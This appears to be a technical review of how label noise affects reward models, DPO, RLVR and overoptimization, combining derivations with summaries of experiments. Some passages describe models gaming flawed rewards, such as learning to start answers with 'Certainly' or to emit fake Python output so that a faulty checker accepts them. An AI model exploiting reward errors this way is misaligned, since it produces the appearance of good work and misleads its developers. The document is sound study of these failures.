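A model trained on judgments that contain mistakes doesn't necessarily repeat them. A noise ceiling limits how well a model can agree with noisy test data, not how close it can come to the true scores. If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, a model that matches the true scores perfectly will have a correlation of only 0.71 with that rater's scores.

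Suppose 10,000 people each compare a different pair of answers, and in every pair only one answer cites a source. Everyone prefers the answer with the source, but 25% click the wrong button. The recorded choices will favour the answer with the source 7,500 times, give or take 90. A model can learn this preference perfectly from these records. It will then match 100% of the choices people intended, but only 75% of new choices recorded in the same way, and no model can do better on those.

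Noisy test labels make good models look worse than they are and shrink the measured differences between them. If a model picks the intended answer with probability a, and a share ε of the test labels is flipped at random, its measured accuracy is ε + (1 − 2ε)a. At a flip rate of 25%, models that are right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time score 65%, 70% and 75%.

### What random flips do to a preference

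Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B. A wins a recorded choice if someone prefers A and no flip occurs, or if someone prefers B and a flip does occur:

recorded share for A = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows how far the records are from an even split:

recorded share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If each recorded choice is flipped with probability ε, every preference's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. This factor is positive when ε is below one half, so the answer that most people prefer still wins most of the recorded choices. At one half, the records contain no information about which answer people prefer, and above one half, most recorded choices favor the less popular answer.

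A weaker preference takes more data to detect. If opinion is fairly evenly split, the winning share in n recorded choices has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For the share to be two standard errors away from 50%, n must be at least

n = 1 / ((1 − 2ε)² × (p − ½)²)

If 60% of people prefer A, this takes 100 choices without flips and 400 choices with a flip rate of 25%.

| Flip rate | Recorded share if 80% prefer A | Factor 1 − 2ε | Data needed, relative to no flips |
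|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 65% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 45% | 53% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

The extra choices can be about different pairs. In the example with the sources, each pair had only one label, and the model learned from what the pairs had in common.

Flipped labels shrink the score differences that a reward model learns, as do random choices by annotators who have no preference. A flip rate of 25% has the same effect as half of the annotators choosing at random. A reward model can therefore rank answers correctly and still understate how much better the best ones are. This matters in RLHF because developers weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

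The argument depends on four assumptions:

- Errors are independent of one another and of what the answers contain.
- Annotators have no shared bias that puts the majority on the wrong side.
- The dataset is large enough to make up for the weaker signal.
- The model learns patterns that hold across many pairs and doesn't memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones.

The first assumption fails if some kinds of pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose one pair in five depends on noticing a subtle factual error, and annotators reverse 60% of those choices but only 10% of the rest. The overall flip rate is 20%, but a model that can recognise the harder pairs will learn to prefer the answers with errors in them. The flip rate has to be below one half for every kind of pair the model can tell apart, not just on average.

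### A guarantee for preference training

In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) prove a related result for methods that don't use a separate reward model. The best known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The theorem also covers two similar methods, IPO and SLiC.

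The theorem covers a simple case with two kinds of prompts and two possible one-word answers, say "yes" and "no". "Yes" is correct for one kind of prompt and "no" for the other. Inside the model, each prompt is a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the two kinds form two clusters. γ measures how tightly packed each cluster is. There are N training prompts, split evenly between the two kinds, and each label flips independently with probability ε.

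The theorem requires at least 25 prompts and 64 dimensions, clusters that point in sufficiently different directions, and training that stops after a limited number of steps. The flip rate must also stay some distance below one half:

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²), the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is at most

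c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

C and c are constants. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second formula, so once the conditions hold, the guarantee is the same at 5% noise as at 30%. But more noise raises the amount of data needed to satisfy the first formula. For loosely packed clusters, N must grow at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic terms, which is the same dependence on ε as in the simple derivation. Looser clusters (smaller γ) also require more data, and halving γ has about the same effect as raising the flip rate from zero to 25%.

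Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's datasets about AI behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. One was about willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate), and the other about a desire to remove safety precautions. The model's internal representations of the two sides were 18.3 units apart in the first dataset and 5.1 in the second, and accuracy withstood a higher flip rate in the first. Separation also depends on the model. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B separated the two sides less and tolerated less noise, while an instruction-tuned version of the 8B model separated them more and tolerated more.

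Real chatbot answers differ in many ways at once, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how much noise their own dataset can tolerate. But the theorem suggests that noise destroys subtle distinctions first. A reward model trained on noisy labels could lose the ability to choose between two good answers and still keep most of its overall accuracy, because it would still give obviously bad answers low scores.

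Im and Li also expect the theorem to hold when flip rates vary between labels, with the average rate in place of ε. This is reasonable if the variation is unrelated to content. It fails in the example with subtle factual errors, where the average flip rate was 20% but the majority was wrong on one pair in five.

### Flipping labels on purpose

Much of the belief that preference training tolerates noise comes from two experiments from 2024. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct and reversed some of them. They then used these preferences to train a 770-million-parameter language model with DPO, once to summarise Reddit posts and once to reply in conversations. They counted how often the reward model preferred the language model's output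 after this training to its output before.

Below a flip rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at a flip rate of 45%. At 50%, where the labels are pure noise, it won fewer than half, so training had made the model worse.

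The derivation predicts this accelerating decline. The information in each label is roughly proportional to (1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so 100 labels with a 30% flip rate carry about as much information as 16 clean ones. At 40% they carry about as much as four, and at 45% about as much as one. A large dataset can lose most of its information before the model's performance drops much, but further losses then lower performance quickly.

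Gao and colleagues also compared three kinds of noise: flips with the same probability for every pair, flips that were more likely for close pairs, and random errors in the scores behind the choices. At the same overall rate, all three did similar harm. But none of them consistently favoured one kind of answer, such as longer ones. The preferences treated as correct came from a reward model trained on human choices, so the experiment shows how well a language model can recover the reward model's preferences, not people's.

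Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out choices. Shen and colleagues concluded that performance is largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a reward model's accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, it keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses 35% of its advantage over guessing. The lowest share of accuracy kept was 79%, for Llama2-7B on HH-RLHF. If that model's accuracy was 65% without flips, it would have fallen to 51%, barely better than chance.

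HH-RLHF had the lowest figure for three of the four models, possibly because it already contained many errors. The effects of separate sets of random flips multiply. If 25% of the labels were already wrong at random, flipping another 30% would leave 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the original signal, the same as flipping 40% of clean labels. The amount of added noise a model can tolerate therefore depends on how noisy the dataset already was.

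As the flip rate rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected from the derivation, but the models mostly ranked the answers in the same order. For models trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies shrank from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30% added flips, presumably because the original model was overconfident.

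### Does a noisy reward change the outcome?

In reinforcement learning, a model generates the answers it learns from, so it can come to produce the kinds of answers that the reward gets wrong. Researchers in 2026 disagreed about how much harm noisy rewards do in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks an answer against an answer key, or runs code through tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. With the common algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model answers the same problem several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers that scored above average more likely.

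Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that random errors mainly affect the speed of learning. They summarise the errors in one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the probability that a correct answer gets the reward, and the false-positive rate is the probability that an incorrect one does. J is therefore the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers. If each reward flips with probability ε, J = (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, which is the same factor as for preferences.

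In Rad and colleagues' equations, incorrect answers gradually disappear whenever J is positive, provided the model sometimes finds a correct answer to begin with. With J at 0.5, this takes roughly twice as many training steps. For the same flip rate, the preference derivation gave a fourfold increase in data. The results differ because Rad and colleagues' main equations describe the average push on the model and leave out the chance variation in a limited sample of answers.

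They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| J | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
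| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The results changed direction near J = 0, as predicted. But training stopped after two passes through the data, when the two models with J = 0.3 had achieved only 40% and 23% of the gain from clean rewards. The experiment doesn't show whether they would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about the final level.

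J doesn't determine the speed on its own either, since the two models with J = 0.3 improved by different amounts. When 13% of answers are correct, a program that rejects 70% of the correct ones rewards about 4% of all answers, while one that accepts 70% of the incorrect ones rewards about 74%. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the push towards correct answers is more than twice as strong in the first case.

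Noise can also change the final outcome if developers penalize the model for moving away from the original model, as they usually do in RLHF. Training then settles where the penalty for moving further would cancel the gain in reward. A smaller J reduces that gain, so the model settles closer to where it started and makes more mistakes, however long training continues. Developers could restore the balance by weakening the penalty in proportion, but this would also make overoptimization easier.

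### Small losses or destructive ones?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, there was a fixed probability that all the test results for the model's group of answers would be reversed. On error-free tests, models trained with up to 20% noise scored within one percentage point of the model trained on clean rewards. The loss was 1.4 points at 25% noise, 2.0 points at 30%, and substantial at 40%.

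This is direct evidence that a model can become more accurate than the signal it learned from. But the size of the loss is uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of the 90 test problems.

The pattern of errors also mattered. At 10% noise, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891. Reversing all the test results of individual answers lowered it to 0.864, and reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but the structure of GRPO may explain the differences. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and every reward flips, the answers still get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. If only one reward flips, one wrong answer gets the highest reward in the group, and the model becomes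 more likely to repeat it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They put wrong answers in the answer key for mathematics problems and kept them throughout training. The wrong answers were mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they then trained. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. Earlier work had reported much smaller losses with a key that was supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct.

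Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries that people wrote to answer them. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. At 10% noise, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, which is within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. The largest losses in mathematics came with far more noise than the 20% to 30% that Plesner and colleagues describe as tolerable. BIRD was also well above that range, with 62% of its examples needing correction.

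The two kinds of error also behave differently when a model sees the same problem repeatedly. Suppose it sees each problem nine times and the noise rate is 20%. If errors are redrawn each time, the reward is wrong most of the time for only about 2% of problems, but if errors are fixed in the data, it is wrong every time for 20% of them. Zhu and Kang trained on the 600 BIRD examples ten times, so the models saw each wrong query repeatedly.

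Errors that stay the same throughout training don't fully explain the conflict. The flipped labels in the 2024 preference experiments also stayed the same, but the models still learned most of the correct order because random errors on different pairs partly cancel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that a more important difference is whether errors correlate with the model's own mistakes. It cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with reversed rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

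Zhu and Kang's training records support this explanation. Their model earned an average reward 149% higher from the wrong answer key than from the correct one, because the wrong key contained answers the model already tended to give. Training made the model more confident in those answers and less likely to explore alternatives. A random wrong answer would rarely match anything the model produced, so it would mostly withhold rewards instead of reinforcing a particular mistake.

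No experiment in this dispute separately varies whether errors are fixed or redrawn and whether they are random or copied from the model's mistakes. Researchers could run four versions of the same training run, one for each combination, all at the same error rate. If fixed random errors did little harm and fixed copies of the model's mistakes did a lot, Gupta and Joshi's explanation would be right.

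### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test by giving the reward program simple, consistent faults. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. A program that always rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

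Consistently accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. In one test, the program rewarded any answer containing the word "Certainly". A model learned to begin with that word and mostly continued to reason correctly. However, its accuracy stopped improving early, at about 64% compared with 86% for clean training, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi's review. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1%. The model had learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result.

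The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, learning leveled off when the program accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Accepting answers that were off in only one of these directions produced fewer errors but caused a collapse. The random-flip derivation assumes a constant flip rate, but here the model changed the rate by producing more of the answers that the program misjudged.

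Models also differ in how they respond to random errors. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Much of the evidence that models tolerate noise comes from one family, Qwen. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a version of it.

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. In one study, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The model may already have seen the benchmark, since it could complete 55% of the problems exactly after reading the first 60% of the text. Training may also have made it use skills it already had. An improvement under noisy rewards is therefore proof that the model learned from them only if random rewards don't produce the same improvement.

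### From answer keys to human judgments

The rewards in these experiments came from tests and answer keys, so applying the results to human judgments is an inference. The BIRD errors are human mistakes, but people made them while writing database queries, a task that usually has a correct answer. When people choose between two chatbot answers, there may be no correct choice for an error to reverse.

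RLHF also trains a reward model on the labels, and this extra step can turn random errors into consistent ones. Suppose only a few of the pairs in a preference dataset include a table, and by chance the annotators' mistakes favour the answer with the table. The reward model then learns to score tables slightly too highly. It repeats this error whenever an answer includes a table, and a language model can learn to exploit it. More labels would make such accidental biases smaller, as the random-flip argument predicts, but a limited dataset can leave some in the reward model.

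Human preferences therefore resemble the random flips in Rad and colleagues' experiment when the reward model learns from them. When the language model learns from those preferences through the reward model, they may resemble the consistent faults in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. The experiments with DPO avoid this second problem because they have no separate reward model. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues saw a gradual decline and no collapse at moderate flip rates.

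### Predicting human choices

Models that reach similar scores on noisy human data can have learned different things. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. Each learned to predict a participant's next choice from the instructions, what the participant had seen, and the choices and outcomes so far.

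Oh and Gobet scored the models by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the choice each person made, averaged over choices, in units called nats. Lower scores are better, but randomness in people's choices limits how low they can go. If someone picks one of two options 80% of the time and the other 20%, with no pattern to the exceptions, even a model that predicts these probabilities exactly will score 0.50 on average.

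The fairest comparison is among the eight models that could process equally long records of a session. On new participants in experiments from the training data, these eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537, a gap of 0.028 nats. The best gave people's actual choices about 3% more probability than the worst. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data scored 0.524, within that range. On 18 experiments that weren't in the training data, the gap among the eight was 0.244 nats, or about 28% in probability, and larger models did clearly better.

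Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for experiments like those in Psych-101. The models' similar scores suggest a ceiling, but the models hadn't completely stopped improving. The last doubling of the training data improved the largest model's score by 0.008 nats, compared with 0.016 for the first. Training more of the smallest Qwen model's parameters improved its score from 0.528 to 0.513, a change about half the size of the 0.028-nat range. Oh and Gobet also acknowledge that Psych-101 may contain patterns that this way of training can't extract, in which case the scores would reflect a limit of the method rather than the data.

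The results on new experiments show why a ceiling on prediction is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Noise in people's choices may prevent a better model from scoring much higher on familiar experiments, even if it has learned more general patterns. A new experiment can reveal the difference because the model must apply those patterns in a different situation.

But the larger models' advantage on new experiments didn't necessarily come from learning more from the human choices. A tenfold larger Qwen model already scored 0.118 nats better on those experiments before this training, and its advantage was still 0.104 afterwards. On familiar experiments, where the smaller models had examples to learn from, training helped them catch up, and the advantage shrank from 0.062 to 0.014.

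Training on more choices from the same experiments may not help a model with new experiments either. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones. Oh and Gobet varied the number of participants while keeping all 160 experiments in the data, so they couldn't measure the benefit of adding new kinds of experiments. They suspect this would help more than adding participants.

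## When does training fit the noise of particular people?

Random mistakes in labels mostly slow learning down, as long as the reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs of answers. But it may instead memorise individual wrong labels, or learn the habits of the few people who supplied most of the labels. A language model trained against the reward model can then learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates.

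Developers usually test a reward model on pairs held out from the same dataset and labelled by the same people. This detects memorised labels fairly well, but it can miss a habit that runs through all the labels, and it reveals little about how the model scores answers unlike those in the dataset.

### Memorising individual labels

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the labels that a reward model gets most wrong pull hardest on its scores. Each label pulls on the gap between two scores with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model scores A two points above B, it gives A an 88% probability of being chosen. A label for A then widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.88.

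Suppose that answers with a source are always better than answers without one, but 25% of the labels are wrong. The effects of the correct and wrong labels balance when the gap between the two answers' scores reaches 1.1 points and the model gives the sourced answer a probability of 75%, because 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25 × 0.75. The average loss is then 0.56, and no model can do better on new labels. A model can get below 0.56 on the training labels only by using details that identify individual pairs, such as an odd phrase, to learn which pairs have wrong labels. A training loss well below 0.56 would therefore be a sign of memorisation.

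In real data nobody knows the flip rate, so researchers compare accuracy on training pairs with accuracy on held-out pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for HH-RLHF in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. During the first pass through the data, the two accuracies rose almost together. In later passes, training accuracy kept rising while held-out accuracy stalled or fell slightly.

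The risk of memorisation is greatest for pairs of nearly equal answers, because no general pattern predicts their labels. To find these pairs, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. In one pair, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both replies only asked what kind of running or program the user had in mind. The average gap for that pair was 0.003. For about 25% of all pairs, the average gap was negative. The models had not memorised the labels on those pairs, since on average they still preferred the rejected answer after training.

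Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by this gap, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six models did much better. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful too.

This doesn't prove that the labels with the lowest gaps were mistakes. Wang and colleagues chose those pairs because they contradicted the usual pattern, so a model trained on them alone would learn the opposite pattern even if every label were sincere. Labels from GPT-4 on the held-out pairs are more independent evidence. They matched 96% of the original labels in the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 16% in the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 could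 still share some of the reward models' biases.

The same study shows that testing a reward model on the original labels can be misleading. Wang and colleagues compared a standard reward model with versions trained with the suspect labels reversed or softened. The standard model scored highest on the original held-out labels, where its accuracy peaked after roughly one pass through the data. Its accuracy on GPT-4's labels fluctuated, and the other versions did better on them overall. They conclude that the standard model was overfitting to noise.

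The held-out pairs were new to the model, so memorised labels can't explain that result. The model must have learned something that the training and held-out labels had in common and GPT-4's labels lacked. That could be an error many annotators made, or a real preference that GPT-4's labels don't reflect. Labels from a second group of people would help to settle which.

The second group would also have to judge pairs that were not used in training. If two people agree on 63% of pairs, a model that has only memorised one person's label for every training pair will match a new rater on 63% of those pairs but on only 50% of new ones. Researchers also need to keep all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data.

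In a later test, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in a set of 40,000 pairs. Their method scores each answer from a small number of active features. With 40% of the labels flipped, it beat a standard reward model by up to 16.7%. It did about as well as a standard model trained with only 10% to 20% of the labels flipped, so the noisy labels held information that standard training did not extract. But even without added flips, the new method was up to 13.3 points ahead on the main test sets, so much of its advantage may have little to do with memorising wrong labels.

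### Learning the habits of a few raters

A reward model can learn one person's habit as easily as a preference that everyone shares. Say ten people label a dataset, and one of them does 60% of the work. That person picks the answer with a bulleted list 90% of the time. The other nine, like people in general, pick it 40% of the time. Together, they pick the list in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70% of pairs. A reward model that always prefers lists will match 70% of new choices by the same ten people, if they split the work the same way, but only 40% of choices by people in general.

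More labels from the same ten people would only make the habit easier to learn. How well a dataset averages out such habits depends on how evenly the raters share the work. If rater i supplies a share w_i of the labels, and habits vary independently from person to person, then

effective number of raters = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²)

The effective number of raters is ten when ten people do equal shares of the work, but 2.6 when one person does 60% of it and the other nine split the rest evenly.

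An early study, Geva, Goldberg and Berant's *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), examined three language-understanding datasets in which a small number of crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models were more accurate when also given an identifier for each example's writer. They could identify the most productive writers from the text, and they often did worse on examples by people who had written none of the training data. Geva and colleagues recommended that training and test sets come from different annotators.

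The effect could be smaller in preference data, because a choice between two ready-made answers carries fewer traces of the person who made it than the sentences those crowdworkers wrote.

In *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 21,474 PRISM pairs from 1,113 participants predicted the choices of 278 other participants on held-out pairs with 64.0% accuracy. To measure how much the model's accuracy depends on having trained on the same raters, researchers also need its accuracy on new pairs from the original 1,113 participants. The difference would probably be small here, because the training participants supplied only about 19 pairs each on average and no small group could dominate. The risk of fitting the noise of particular people is much greater when a dozen annotators label the whole dataset.

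Sometimes a developer wants to learn a rater's habits. Raj also predicted each participant's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 by fitting a line from the reward model's output to that person's ratings. The tests used held-out ratings from the same people, which suits the goal of learning their habits.

| Method | Typical error on new ratings (points) |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.7 |
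| Each person's line, pulled towards the average | 23.3 |

Separate lines overfit people with few ratings. The third method corrects this by giving each person's own estimate a weight of

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of the real differences between people, and V is the error variance of the estimate for that person. This is the formula for reliability, with people in place of items. Someone with many ratings has a small V and keeps most of their own line, while someone with six ratings gets a line closer to the average.

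A new person has no ratings, so the method can only use the average line for them. Demographic information hardly helps. Raj checked age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English, and only gender had a detectable link with how people used the scale, explaining 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

### Why picking the highest score amplifies error

To find the best answer, a developer can generate several and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Even if scores are correct on average across all the answers, the selected answer's score is too high on average, because an answer is more likely to be selected when an error raises its score.

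The size of this effect follows from classical test theory. The best straight-line prediction of a true score T from an observed score X has the slope Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability ρ. When true scores and errors both follow normal distributions, this line gives the exact average:

expected true score − mean = ρ × (observed score − mean)

When a noisy rater picks the best of several answers, the winner's score tends to overstate its quality, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose one rater with a reliability of 0.5 scores 16 answers whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1. The error variance is then 1, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of √2 = 1.41. The highest of 16 normal values lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winner's observed score is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean, twice its expected true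 score of 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Choosing by true scores would have gained 1.77, so noisy selection still achieves 71% of the possible improvement.

Scores from a new rater would average 1.25 and show the exaggeration. A second set of scores from the original rater would show only part of it, because that person's one-off errors would change but their personal tastes would not.

For a reward model, ρ is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real quality. A reward model always gives a particular answer the same score, so scoring the highest-scoring answer again gives no new information. If the model's errors are normally distributed, the real quality of the highest-scoring answer keeps rising as the number of answers grows, although more slowly than its score.

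Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, can remove the gain. For example, a reward model might score quality perfectly except that 1 answer in 100, good or bad, contains something that earns it a random bonus of 10 to 1,000 points. If any candidates have a bonus, the one with the largest is almost always chosen, and it is on average no better than a random answer.

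| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | about 0 |

The last column rises and then falls. The fall is overoptimization, in which selecting or training harder against a reward model makes real quality worse.

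An ordinary test set would rank these two reward models in the wrong order. On random pairs of answers, the one with normal errors picks the better answer 75% of the time. The one with rare huge errors does so 99% of the time, because only about 2% of pairs contain an answer with a bonus, and it still picks the better answer in half of those. New raters would have to judge the answers each reward model scores highest, because judging the same kind of random pairs would produce the same ranking.

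Reward models that estimate more quantities separately can also leave more errors to exploit. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares two ways of learning about K answers when annotators label every pair n times. One method gives each answer a single score, using the labels from all K − 1 of its comparisons. The other estimates a separate preference for each pair from only n labels, and the guaranteed limit on its largest error is about √K times as high, or about four times as high for 16 answers. The single-score method has this advantage only if people's preferences fit single scores, which circular preferences don't.

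### Overoptimization with and without label noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *AlpacaFarm* that label noise can cause overoptimization. They built a simulator that used language models in place of human annotators, and compared its labels with those of 16 crowdworkers. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs, optimized a 7-billion-parameter language model against them, and measured how often its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model.

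With human labels, this win rate rose and then fell as optimization continued. It kept rising when the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt that always gave the same verdict on a given pair of responses, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did. Dubois and colleagues used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of their labels to reproduce the human pattern.

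They then tested these changes separately, using best-of-n sampling. Without flips, neither the single GPT-4 prompt nor the pool of 13 led to a decline. Adding flips seemed to produce a decline even with the single prompt, and the effect was strongest with flips and the pool together. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and the lowest that caused a decline was 25%.

The 25% flip rate isn't a general threshold. The decline grew fairly steadily with the flip rate, and choosing from more answers might have revealed a decline at 17.5%. Dubois and colleagues adopted 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced the effect, so the resemblance to the human results is not independent evidence that people reverse a quarter of their choices.

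Random flips are not biased in any direction, but a reward model trained on a limited number of them makes consistent errors, as in the earlier example with tables. Optimization then finds the answers where those errors are largest. If the errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, real quality would keep rising, though more slowly than the scores. The decline in real quality therefore suggests that some errors were unusually large or grew as the answers became less typical.

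The human results also have a weakness, because the same pool of crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Training on human labels with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the win rate from 44% to 55%, while training on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt raised it to 50%. Dubois and colleagues had admitted only crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. These crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the one with a list 69% of the time. Optimization increased the average answer length from 278 characters to 570 for the best of 16. New raters who cared less about length might have seen a smaller improvement.

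*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models and then scored the optimized answers, so the researchers could measure real quality exactly. They trained five small reward models on the same labels from different random starting points, then chose the best of up to 12,500 answers by the average of the five scores. This caused no overoptimization when the labels were clean, but it did when 25% of them were flipped. The five models had learned from the same wrong labels, so they probably shared some errors, which averaging can't remove.

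The models also disagreed much more when labels were noisy. Scoring each answer by the lowest of the five models' scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented the decline in best-of-n sampling. With PPO, these methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Newer experiments show that overoptimization doesn't require label noise. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used a gold reward model but added no label flips. Ordinary PPO still raised the smaller reward model's scores while the gold model's scores eventually fell. They attribute this to "unsupported" answers, which contain a word or word fragment that was extremely unlikely at that point, judging by the reward model's training data. In one run, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of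 comparisons involving supported answers and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Unsupported answers became more common as training continued.

Dai and colleagues then flipped 15% of the labels for one of the reward models. Every training method ended with a lower gold score than before, though their own method, which discourages unsupported answers, still improved steadily. So label noise can reduce quality even at a flip rate lower than any that caused a decline in *AlpacaFarm*. In a separate test with a smaller dataset, overoptimization began earlier, as we would expect if too few labels cause the same kind of errors in a reward model as noisy labels do.

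In another of their experiments, a reward model predicted 82.9% of held-out preferences correctly. A language model trained against it with PPO beat its original version in 51% of comparisons halfway through training, but in only 47% at the end. With the same reward model, the method that avoids unsupported answers reached 62%. The reward model's held-out accuracy therefore couldn't have predicted which language model would get worse. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so new human raters have yet to confirm the result.

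Duan and colleagues had two experts compare 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a language model trained against the new reward model and one from the same language model before that training. On average, the experts preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 31%. This is the right kind of test for errors that optimization exploits, but 50 pairs are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

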